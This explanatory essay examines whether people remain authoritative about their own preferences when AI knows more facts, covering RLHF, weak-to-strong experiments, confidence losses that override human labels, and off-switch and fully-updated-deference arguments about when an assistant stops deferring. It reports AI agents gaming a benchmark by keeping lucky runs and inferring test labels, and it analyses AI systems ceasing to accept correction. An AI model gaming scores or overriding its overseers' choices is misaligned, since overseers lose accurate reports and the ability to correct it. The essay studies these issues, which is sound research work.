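# Human authority on questions of preference and value when AI knows more of the facts

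## What it means to say that people are the ground truth about their own wants

Human oversight of AI means that people check, correct and steer what AI systems do. This gets harder as the systems come to know more than their supervisors, but how much harder depends on the question. Suppose someone asks Ruth whether a proof is valid, whether she would rather spend a week's holiday walking in the hills or on the beach, and whether her city's new cap on rents is just.

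The proof is valid if each step follows from the steps before it, whether or not Ruth thinks so. If she calls it valid and line 14 divides by zero, she is wrong. With the holidays, "the beach" is the correct answer because Ruth ranks the beach above the hills, and new facts about the beach could change the answer only by changing her ranking. The rent cap is harder to classify. The answer depends partly on facts, such as whether landlords will let fewer flats, and partly on how much the security of present tenants should weigh against the needs of people still looking for a home. Philosophers disagree about whether a correct weighting exists apart from anyone's attitudes (moral realists think it does).

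Ruth's ranking of the holidays is a preference, a word that covers tastes, priorities and trade-offs. When she calls the rent cap just or unjust, she makes a value judgment, which is a judgment that something is good, bad, right, wrong or more important than something else. She may be saying more than what she prefers.

### How human choices enter AI training

The standard way to teach a language model what people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer shows human raters two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, if two scores differ by *d*, the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^−d). A difference of zero gives a 50% chance, and a difference of one gives about 73%.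 Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Ground truth is engineers' term for the answers they use to check whether a label or prediction is correct. For a reward model, the raters' choices are the ground truth. If a rater preferred answer A and the reward model scored B higher, the reward model is wrong.

Fact-checking works differently, because whether a sentence is accurate depends on the world and not on what a rater says about it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared human raters with an AI fact-checker that had a search engine, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI matched the reference label for accuracy 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average rater and 80.6% for a majority vote among raters. Careful human raters also supplied the reference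 labels, and they could be wrong too.

The study's ordinary raters came from an online pool and had no particular skill at checking facts, so its figures don't show how the AI compares with professionals. The same is true of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.9% on a mixed set of hard questions, while the majority vote of online participants scored 49.9%. But it is no longer safe to assume that specialists outperform AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute observe that AI systems can now solve expert-level problems, though they also fail in ways that people do not expect.

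### The argument in steps

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) states a common worry that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and comes to outperform it, starts from the same concern. A supervisor is weak when the model being supervised could produce more accurate labels. For questions about what people want, the reply to this worry has three steps.

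1. A supervisor is weak only relative to a correct answer that holds independently of her. Without such an answer, "less accurate" has nothing to refer to.
2. On the question of what a person wants, that person's own attitudes fix the correct answer.
3. So on that question the person has no independent answer to fall short of, and is not a weak supervisor.

Jain and colleagues summarize this by writing that human preferences define a "slice" of data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. Their fact-checking results neither support nor weaken the claim, since it is supposed to hold by definition. In a forum post about the same research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues write "human values" in that sentence instead of "human preferences". The difference is large because Step 2 is plausible for Ruth's holiday, but extending it to values would also cover the rent cap, where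 moral realists reject it.

There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is about attitudes, but a supervisor supplies labels, such as clicks, ratings or sentences, and a tired rater can click the wrong box. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, objected that people's responses do not give direct access to an underlying truth and may need quite sophisticated interpretation before anyone can act on them. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people can be inaccurate about their own values under time pressure or with the wrong incentives, which they called a matter of "empirical accuracy", but that by definition nothing counts as a human value unless humans hold it. They conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and suggested that humans are the source of information about human values, which Steiner accepted.

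The claim that people are the ground truth about their own wants is therefore narrower than it sounds. An AI could be right about what Ruth wants when her click is wrong, but it would be wrong if it contradicted her attitudes themselves.

### Three ways in which a person's word can count

Ruth tells her husband that she wants to go to a party that night. He has watched her come home miserable from parties for fifteen years, and he thinks she would rather stay in. Normally Ruth's word is the best available evidence of what she wants, which gives her evidential authority, but on the subject of parties she may have lost that authority to him. She still has constitutive authority, because her own attitude makes the answer correct and no independent fact could show it wrong. If her husband is right, it is because Ruth prefers an evening at home, not because he does. Whether or not he is right,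 she also has the right to decide if she will go, even when someone else would decide better.

Their six-year-old wants to go too. Nobody doubts that he wants to, and his own attitude makes it true, but his parents decide whether he goes. In the car, Ruth is entitled to take the slow road even though her husband knows a quicker one, but her attitudes don't determine which road is quicker.

Arguments for keeping people involved in AI training tend to shift from one of these kinds of authority to another. Right after their definitional claim, Jain and colleagues add that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. Xu and colleagues likewise say that value judgments need human grounding particularly in unfamiliar situations, where AI cannot reliably tell what humans want. These are claims about evidence that better AI could overturn, and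 Steiner expects it to. He argues that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict and use the prediction as feedback, without the committee having to meet.

Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would first have to check whether the predictions were accurate, which takes some form of human input. They agreed that if the predictions proved accurate, people could be consulted less often, but would still have to be consulted sometimes because values change. Neither side's point affects constitutive authority, because a prediction of what Ruth wants is good only if it matches what Ruth wants, however seldom anyone asks her.

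### How well people know their own minds

Philosophers call the special standing of a person's word about her own mind first-person authority. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, describes it as a presumption that a speaker is not mistaken when she sincerely says what she believes, wants or intends. Listeners make no such presumption when she describes someone else's mind. Other people's evidence may overturn what she says about herself, but on Davidson's view she keeps a special claim to be right even then, whereas a notoriously bad observer loses all credibility as an eyewitness. Philosophers disagree about where this authority comes from. Some of those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) trace it to a direct awareness of one's own mental states, and others to a social rule of deferring to speakers about themselves. Still others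 think that people have to interpret themselves. In an example of Krista Lawlor's, a woman standing by her son's crib notices the words "have another" in her mind, imagines holding a newborn, feels happy, and infers that she wants another child. Lawlor argues in *Elusive reasons* that such self-descriptions carry authority partly because they reliably express the attitudes that go on to govern a person's choices. On any of these accounts, Ruth's saying "the beach" is a good default reason to believe that she wants the beach, though it doesn't guarantee that she does.

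People are much worse at knowing why they want things than at knowing what they want. In studies that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented in 1977, subjects routinely misidentified what had influenced them. Some said they preferred a product for its quality when all the products were identical and its position had apparently driven the choice. In a later experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked people to write down their reasons for liking or disliking some puzzles before rating them. Their ratings matched the time they spent playing less closely than did the ratings of people who hadn't written down reasons. The psychologist Emily Pronin gave the name "introspection illusion" to people's mistaken belief that they see directly into the origins of their mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later limited the 1977 conclusion to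 unconscious causes and held that people do have privileged access to the causes of what they do consciously. A subject who praised the quality of an identical product was wrong about why she preferred it, but may still have been right that she did. The evidence therefore casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their rankings. Still, if the position of the goods produced a ranking, it is unclear how far that ranking can serve as a standard of correctness.

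### Two objections

Someone can accept that attitudes determine what a person wants and still doubt that anyone should train an AI on them. Preferences may be confused. Steiner points out that people answer differently in different contexts, that their conclusions depend on what they have read and how the arguments were framed, and that they sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering, influenced by how the question was put. Preferences may also be uninformed. Ruth may want the beach only because nobody has told her about the building site next to it. Her informed preference, the one she would have if she knew and clearly understood the relevant facts, may be for the hills. Finally, preferences may be manipulated. If the AI that asks Ruth about holidays has first spent an hour showing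 her pictures of beaches, it has partly shaped her ranking, yet step 2 would still count that ranking as the correct answer. Steiner argues that leaving control with actual people allows more manipulation than relying on a prediction of them would.

The other objection is that many judgments mix facts with values. In Davidson's example, someone who claims to have noticed that a house is on fire has special authority about whether she believes it, but none about whether the house is burning. A rater in RLHF is often in the same position. Jain and colleagues list helpfulness, factuality and safety among the things that raters judge. When a rater chooses answer A over answer B, the click does not show how much of the choice came from liking A's tone and how much from mistakenly believing that A had its facts right. Judgments about the rent cap also mix facts with values, on a larger scale.

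If most important judgments are like this, the argument covers little until someone can separate their parts, and results on a simpler sorting problem are discouraging. Xu and colleagues gave people the questions on which the AI was unsure. The combined score was 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar failure to identify reliably where human judgment is preferable. Separating the parts of a judgment is harder because there is no answer key for which part belongs to the person making it, while Xu and colleagues had one that showed where people did better.

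### The debate over handing decisions to AI

In 2026 AI safety researchers are debating how much decision-making people should hand over to AIs, and several proposals rely on a distinction between what AIs know better and what people want. In *Types of handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) separates trusting AIs not to turn on their users from letting them make the decisions. He argues that an honest and obedient AI might still decide badly from its users' point of view, just as a trustworthy chief executive with different values can lead a charity in a direction its board never intended. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes that AIs take over safety research, risk management and strategy while humans keep control of longer-run "values-loaded" decisions, such as how Earth should be governed. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that AIs in charge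 would still need to interview actual people about their values.

Such interviews are useful only if the answers are the people's own. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which a human committee formally commands a superintelligent system but no longer raises objections. Each time it objected in the past, the system patiently explained why the committee was wrong, and the committee changed its mind.

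## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment and its use of human choices as correct answers

To measure how weak a supervisor is, researchers need correct answers to compare her labels with. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the experiment that later work on the question has largely followed, and it is the main source of the idea of people as weak supervisors of stronger machines. The paper came out of OpenAI's work on keeping AI systems in line with people's intentions once the systems are much smarter than people. Its example is a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user had asked or was safe to run, so their ratings would be poor training data.

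OpenAI's team had no model more capable than humans to experiment on, so they studied an analogous problem by having a small language model supervise a large one.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

For each task the team trained three models. The supervisor was a small model that learned from correct answers and then labeled new examples, some of them incorrectly. The student was a larger model that learned only from the supervisor's labels. To measure what the larger model could do, the team trained another copy of it on correct answers and called that copy's accuracy the ceiling. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

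The team then worked out how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student had covered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, for a score of 0.5. A score of 1 means the flawed labels did not reduce the student's accuracy, 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative score means it is worse.

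A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would score higher because a large model has learned a great deal before anyone gives it labels. If it can already tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the labels only have to indicate that it should judge grammar, and labels with some mistakes can do that.

The results partly confirmed this hope. On 22 language tasks, ranging from science questions to the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. The share rose with the size of either model. On chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best move, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

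The remaining task was reward modeling, on data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when their supervisors were close to them in size. The team raised this to 30–40% by first training the models to write answers like those in the dataset, and by stopping the training when accuracy peaked. But they found the peak using the correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates.

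On the language tasks, adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective worked much better. This term strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

### Whose answers counted as correct

A chess puzzle has a best move regardless of what the supervisor thinks. In the reward-modeling task, however, the correct answers were human labelers' choices, as is usual for reward models. The small model learned from half of these choices and then labeled the other half. So the small model was the weak supervisor in this task, and it fell short of a standard set by the human labelers.

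The 10% figure therefore shows that a model that predicts people's choices poorly is also bad at teaching another model to predict them. Burns and colleagues left open why results were so much worse for reward modeling than for the language tasks. Perhaps pretraining teaches a model a lot about grammar and science but little about what OpenAI's labelers preferred.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. When the experiment is applied to such models, humans take the small model's role as supervisor, so something other than human choices has to serve as the correct answers. For the million lines of code, the test is whether the code works. But when a labeler chooses between a warm greeting and a brisk one, the only standard is her own preference.

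Four of the 22 language tasks involve ethical judgments. They come from ETHICS, a dataset that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced to test whether language models can predict widespread moral judgments. In the justice task, a model judges whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable. The deontology task covers duties and excuses. For example, a person asked to walk the dog can reasonably answer that it had a walk 30 minutes ago. In the virtue task, the model decides whether a character trait fits what a person did. In the utilitarianism task, the model ranks experiences by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States.

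Online workers wrote these scenarios, other workers relabeled them, and the researchers discarded those with too little agreement. All the workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. In the justice task, a reason counted as reasonable if the workers could easily imagine an ordinary, sensible person giving it. The correct answers are therefore the ones these workers agreed on. If a student model beats its smaller supervisor on such a task, it is better at predicting a human consensus, but this is not evidence that it understands justice better than people do.

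Discarding the disputed cases also removed any like Ruth's rent cap, where people who know the same facts still disagree. Readers can't tell how the four ethical tasks went, because Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with numbers for confidentiality.

### Copying the supervisor

The team most feared that the student would learn to predict its supervisor. They took the idea from earlier work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which describes a "human simulator", a model that has learned to output what a person would say instead of what is true. These outputs differ only on questions that people get wrong, so good results on questions that people get right don't rule out a human simulator.

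Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. In reward modeling with a large gap between the models, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, possibly because large language models have had no training in predicting small ones. That result may not carry over to future models, which will have had a great deal of training in predicting people. To test what happens when copying is easy, the team added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

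A model that predicts Ruth's verdict on whether a proof is valid will repeat her error about line 14. But if she is asked whether she would rather go to the beach or the hills, her sincere answer is the correct one, so a model that predicts it is right. On questions of pure taste, a developer should therefore want the human simulator. The methods that discourage copying were not designed for these questions, and their arithmetic shows that they would discourage the model from predicting her answer even though it is correct.

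With the confidence loss, the student does not learn from the supervisor's label alone but from a mixture:

training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, Burns and colleagues let α, the weight on the student's own prediction, rise to 0.75. Suppose Ruth labels the beach as her choice, which counts as 1, and the student predicts the hills, which counts as 0. The target is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, so the training pushes the student toward a 75% probability that Ruth prefers the hills, although she has just said that she doesn't. The formula doesn't distinguish questions of preference from questions of fact. If Ruth had labeled a faulty proof as valid and the student had predicted that it was invalid, the same calculation would have helped correct her mistake.

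Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, go further and replace some of the supervisor's labels. They first have the strong model answer questions from a separate dataset, mark its answers against the answer key, and train it to predict the marks. The model can then estimate the probability that it will answer a new question correctly. When the estimate is above 0.8, they train the model on its own answer. Otherwise they use the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and a strong model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on science questions was 83.3%, compared with 77.9% for plain training and a ceiling of 93.4%. This raised the share of the gap recovered from 0.46 to 0.65. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the method also beat plain training but recovered only 0.15 of the gap.

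Lang and colleagues tested the method on science and reading questions, not preferences. For a question of taste, the correct answers would have to be the person's own choices, and "knowing the answer" would mean being able to predict them. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that Ruth prefers the hills, but she picks the beach. If she meant it, the model is wrong, and replacing her label with its prediction removes the correct answer from the training data. If the model had predicted the beach, replacing her label would have changed nothing. Overriding a sincere label about taste can therefore never improve the data, though overriding a label about a fact sometimes can. Lang and colleagues also found that the model's estimate of what it "knows" carries over from science questions to reading, common sense and mathematics. It might also carry over to taste, and a model trained on factual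 questions to judge when its own answers are reliable would then start overruling people about what they like.

### An example with 100 comparisons

How much this matters depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer is factually correct and the other isn't, and she picks the correct one 35 times. In the other 50, the answers differ only in style, so her choice is right by definition. A student trained with one of these methods then reverses 15 of her choices in each half. In the factual pairs, 12 of the reversals correct her mistakes and 3 introduce new ones, while in the style pairs all 15 are mistakes.

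| | Factual pairs (50) | Taste pairs (50) | All pairs (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 35 | 50 | 85 |
| Student | 35 + 12 − 3 = 44 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 79 |

The student is much better than the rater on the factual pairs, where she is weak, but it scores worse overall. If the ceiling is 100, it has recovered (79 − 85) / (100 − 85) = −0.4 of the gap, although on the factual pairs alone the figure would be 0.6. Its net gain on the facts is 9, so it would have scored 94 if it had kept all her taste labels, and it scores higher than she does only if it reverses fewer than nine of them.

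OpenAI's reward-modeling task used human choices as the correct answers. An experimenter who did the same here would give the student 70 out of 100, because the 12 corrections would count as errors along with the other 18 reversals. The score would not distinguish a student that noticed a rater's factual mistake from one that ignored what she liked.

The example assumes that every taste label reports what the rater wants, but real labels contain mistakes. Suppose she misclicked on 6 of the 50 taste pairs, and the student's 15 reversals include all 6. She now scores 35 + 44 = 79 and the student scores 44 + 41 = 85, reversing their earlier scores. Expecting the student to find every misclick is demanding but not absurd. When Burns and colleagues generated labels with purely random errors, which is roughly what misclicks are, students trained on them became substantially more accurate than the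 labels. Correcting a misclick doesn't reduce the rater's constitutive authority. The example also assumes that someone can sort the pairs into correctness and taste, but a single real comparison often depends on both.

### What the experiment was for

Burns and colleagues can fairly reply that they never set out to correct anyone's tastes. They list four abilities they would like to draw out of a superhuman model: judging whether a statement is true, whether code contains security holes, whether some behavior follows a user's instructions, and whether it puts human lives or well-being at risk. They also explicitly assume in their plan that nobody has to settle the hard philosophical questions about human values, or about how to combine different people's values, before building a superhuman AI researcher that is safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. They don't treat this as certain and say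 it needs checking.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, one of the team, describes the aim as teaching a model what truth is through questions people can answer, so that it tells the truth about difficult questions they can't. He also points out that models and people are good at different things. GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, would have beaten anyone at trivia but lost to most educated people at arithmetic. The weak-to-strong framing therefore doesn't imply that people are weak supervisors of every task.

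This defense seems right for code security. An attacker either can get in or can't, so if the model sees a hole that its supervisor missed, she should want it to disagree with her. The defense is less clearly right for instruction following. If Ruth asks an assistant to book something relaxing, whether booking a beach hotel follows her instruction depends on what she finds relaxing and what she had in mind when she asked. The assistant may know far more about hotels than she does and still have no standard for "relaxing" independent of her.

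One of Leike's own plans is to collect people's preferences between answers, with an AI helping the raters, and then use the best weak-to-strong method to train the strongest available model on these preferences as a reward model. Those labels would reflect the raters' tastes as well as their judgments of fact. The better the AI help, the fewer factual mistakes remain for the student to correct, so it has less to gain by departing from the labels. If the rater in the example had picked the correct answer in 47 of the 50 factual pairs, the student could gain at most 3 points on those pairs, and it would lose one point for every taste label it reversed.

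### Weak-to-strong training on preference data in 2026

Researchers have since returned to preference data, where the original results were poorest. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on six datasets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The confidence loss, which had greatly improved results on the language tasks, did not help when they tested a student on the dataset it had learned from. On average, students trained without the confidence loss scored 1.0 percentage points below the ceiling, and students trained with it scored 1.6 points below.

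Some of the gaps were too small for the standard score to make sense. On one dataset, a supervisor predicted 87.97% of the preferences correctly and the ceiling was 88.05%. The student reached 88.79%, less than one point above its supervisor, yet this counted as recovering about 1,000% of the gap. A small model can evidently predict some sets of preferences nearly as well as a large one, which leaves the student hardly any weakness to overcome.

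Le and colleagues also tested each student on datasets it had not learned from, and the losses were larger. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the true labels of a dataset called HelpSteer3 predicted 79% of the choices in that dataset but only 61% of those in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The same model predicted 73% of the choices in Anthropic's data when it was trained on that data instead. Across all the pairings, switching to another dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even when the student was trained on true labels, and plain training on a weak supervisor's labels lowered it by another 1.2. The datasets differ in their prompts, in the style of the answers and in how the preferences were collected, and Le and colleagues cannot say how much each difference contributed. In one of the six, GPT-4 supplied the ratings instead of people. But part of the loss is to be expected if the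 correct answer depends on whose preference is in question, because a model that has learned one group's choices perfectly can still be wrong about another's.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used the problem to test whether AI can do alignment research. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset, and their best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days and reached 0.97. The winning student predicted the recorded preferences almost as well as a copy trained on them directly. But the agents could check their scores without limit, and the researchers caught agents keeping lucky runs and inferring individual test labels from score changes, so 0.97 may be too high for fresh data. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods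 on Anthropic's production preference data with the larger Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

All of these experiments still used people's choices, or GPT-4's, as the standard. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) report an apparent reversal. They trained a very small model on 30% of a set of human preference labels and had it label the rest. Then they trained larger models on its labels, giving more weight to its more confident ones. A label with a probability of 50% had a weight of 0, and one with a probability of 73% had a weight of 0.46. On average, the larger models scored about 5 points higher than models trained on people's own labels for the same examples, even though the small model had matched people's choices only about 65% of the time.

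The small model may have averaged out careless clicks and so represented what people wanted more accurately than their individual labels did. Or it may have replaced unusual tastes with common ones. We can't tell which from the results, because Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often another reward model scored the new answers above those of an earlier version. If that reward model had also learned mainly what most raters like, it would have scored the loss of a minority's preferences as an improvement.

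## An assistant deciding whether to ask first: the off-switch game

In weak-to-strong training, developers choose how far a model may depart from a person's labels. An AI assistant faces a similar choice each time it acts for someone, because it can go ahead on its own estimate of what she wants or ask her first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for an assistant whose only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, the better choice depends on how uncertain the assistant is about those preferences and how often the person makes mistakes.

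Their model is an assistance game, in which a person and an AI receive the same payoff but only the person knows what determines it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind such games, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's coauthors. The AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. The first principle gives the person constitutive authority, since an outcome is good exactly to the extent that she prefers it, and the third gives her evidential authority.

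### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which an assistant is thinking of booking Ruth an expensive hotel. The assistant doesn't know how much the booking would be worth to her and considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely. A negative value means she would rather not have the booking, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant can book, do nothing, or propose the booking and let Ruth approve or reject it. Rejecting the proposal counts as switching the assistant off, which gives the game its name.

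If the assistant books without asking, the expected value is the midpoint of the range, which is 10. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that the booking has a positive value for Ruth. She then approves it, and it is worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that it has a negative value, in which case she rejects it and gets 0. So the expected value of asking is

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking is worth 8 more than booking because Ruth rejects the bookings she would have disliked, which make up 40% of cases and would have been worth −20 to her on average.

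Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the assistant believes, asking is never worse than the best alternative if the person always approves what is good for her and rejects what is bad. Under the same condition, asking is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks its action could be either good or bad for her. The proof works like a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

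### When the person makes mistakes

Ruth may misread the proposal or answer in a hurry. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to people who choose wrongly with some probability. Suppose Ruth does so with probability *e*, however much is at stake. She then approves only a share 1 − *e* of the good bookings and lets through a share *e* of the bad ones:

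0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 30 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 18 − 26*e*.

This is more than 10 only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 31%. If Ruth makes mistakes more often than that, she is better off when the assistant books without asking.

Now suppose the assistant has arranged many trips for Ruth and has narrowed the range to between −5 and 25. The midpoint is still 10, so booking without asking is still worth 10. But the chance that she would dislike the hotel has fallen to one in six, and the average loss in that case is only 2.5. If Ruth never makes mistakes, asking her is now worth 5/6 × 12.5, or about 10.4. If she makes mistakes with probability *e*, asking is worth about 10.4 − 10.8*e*, which is more than 10 only if *e* is below about 4%.

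| Value of the booking to Ruth | Booking | Asking, if she never errs | Asking, if she errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 4% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

If Ruth errs 10% of the time, she is well worth asking in the first row but not in the second. She judges hotels equally well in both, but in the second the assistant already knows most of what it would learn from her answer. Authority that rests on what a person knows therefore shrinks as the AI learns, even if the person knows no less than before.

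The same happens if asking has a downside, such as interrupting Ruth at work. If Ruth makes no mistakes, asking her is worthwhile in the first row as long as the harm to her from the interruption is less than 8. In the second row, the limit is about 0.4.

People probably make mistakes more often in close calls than when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this by setting the probability that a person approves an action worth *U* to her at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β at 10, Ruth approves a booking worth 10 about 73% of the time and a booking worth 40 about 98% of the time. Asking her is then worth about 16.5 in the first row but only 8.4 in the second, where most of the remaining cases are close calls. These errors do less harm when the assistant knows little, but Ruth still loses her authority once it knows a lot.

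In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern when a robot infers a person's preferences from a long series of orders, some of them mistaken. As its estimate improves, the robot obeys her less, until it follows only the orders that are best by her own standard. They still recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, because a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about will obey her less than it should.

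Developers can't avoid the problem by keeping the assistant more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty gives the assistant more reason to ask but reduces the value it produces. They also don't think an AI should always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows where it should go, the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, and showing him a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

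### When the assistant knows facts that the person doesn't

A person can also be a poor judge without making any mistakes, because the assistant has information that she lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a woman who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

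| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by asking only about the new code, which might crash her computer, and running the old code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly.

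But if the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the expected payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that receives the information can make the decision alone without any loss. So knowing more of the facts gives an assistant a reason to bypass a competent person only if it can't pass those facts on to her. Partial explanations are less dependable, and in some of their examples, letting the two sides exchange a limited amount of information makes it best for the assistant to ask less often.

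The result also holds in reverse, so if Ruth could tell the assistant everything she knows, including what she wants, the assistant could decide alone.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, have used this to object to assistance games. Supporters hoped that an AI uncertain about human preferences would accept correction from people, who know something it doesn't. The same uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to find out what they know. Once it has learned everything it can, or "fully updated", it expects to do better by acting on what it has learned than by deferring. If it can foresee this, it may already prefer learning first and acting later to handing over the decision now. According to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a fully updated assistant is indifferent between asking and acting,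 because it already knows what the person will answer and the model includes no penalty for asking. If there were any penalty, the assistant would stop asking.

This does no harm if the AI has learned the right thing. But in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that has wrongly concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favorite color. It defers to people completely about the color, so it asks them. Once they answer "red", it has nothing more to learn from them.

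Alexander also published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the argument. Russell objected that an AI could be certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better one from the start. He added that if its final estimate of human preferences were off by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what a perfect estimate would have brought them, and probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops gathering evidence when it expects to find nothing more of use, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can currently state would by then have settled on something far from what people value. Alexander thinks the dispute depends on whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing will correct.

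One defender of preference uncertainty has argued that fully updated deference is not a strong argument against the approach. In the standard example, the AI considers three possible goals, none of which is what people actually want. If the true goal is among the possibilities and the AI updates correctly, it will be right to stop deferring when it does, because by then it will serve people's preferences better than they could themselves. The defender therefore reduces the problem to two more ordinary ones, without claiming that either is easy. Designers may leave the truth out of the AI's initial beliefs, and competition may favor systems that act effectively over systems that keep their beliefs accurate.

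Paul Christiano, whose earlier work introduced the human simulator, answered in the comments that this misses why many researchers want an AI that accepts correction. They doubt that anyone can write a procedure that would learn human values correctly even from unlimited data, so they want people to be able to intervene when the procedure goes wrong. Uncertainty doesn't provide that safeguard if it keeps an AI correctable only when the procedure is right. Christiano still thought the approach might help if the point of full updating were far off, or if researchers could keep improving their models of human preferences as AI advanced.

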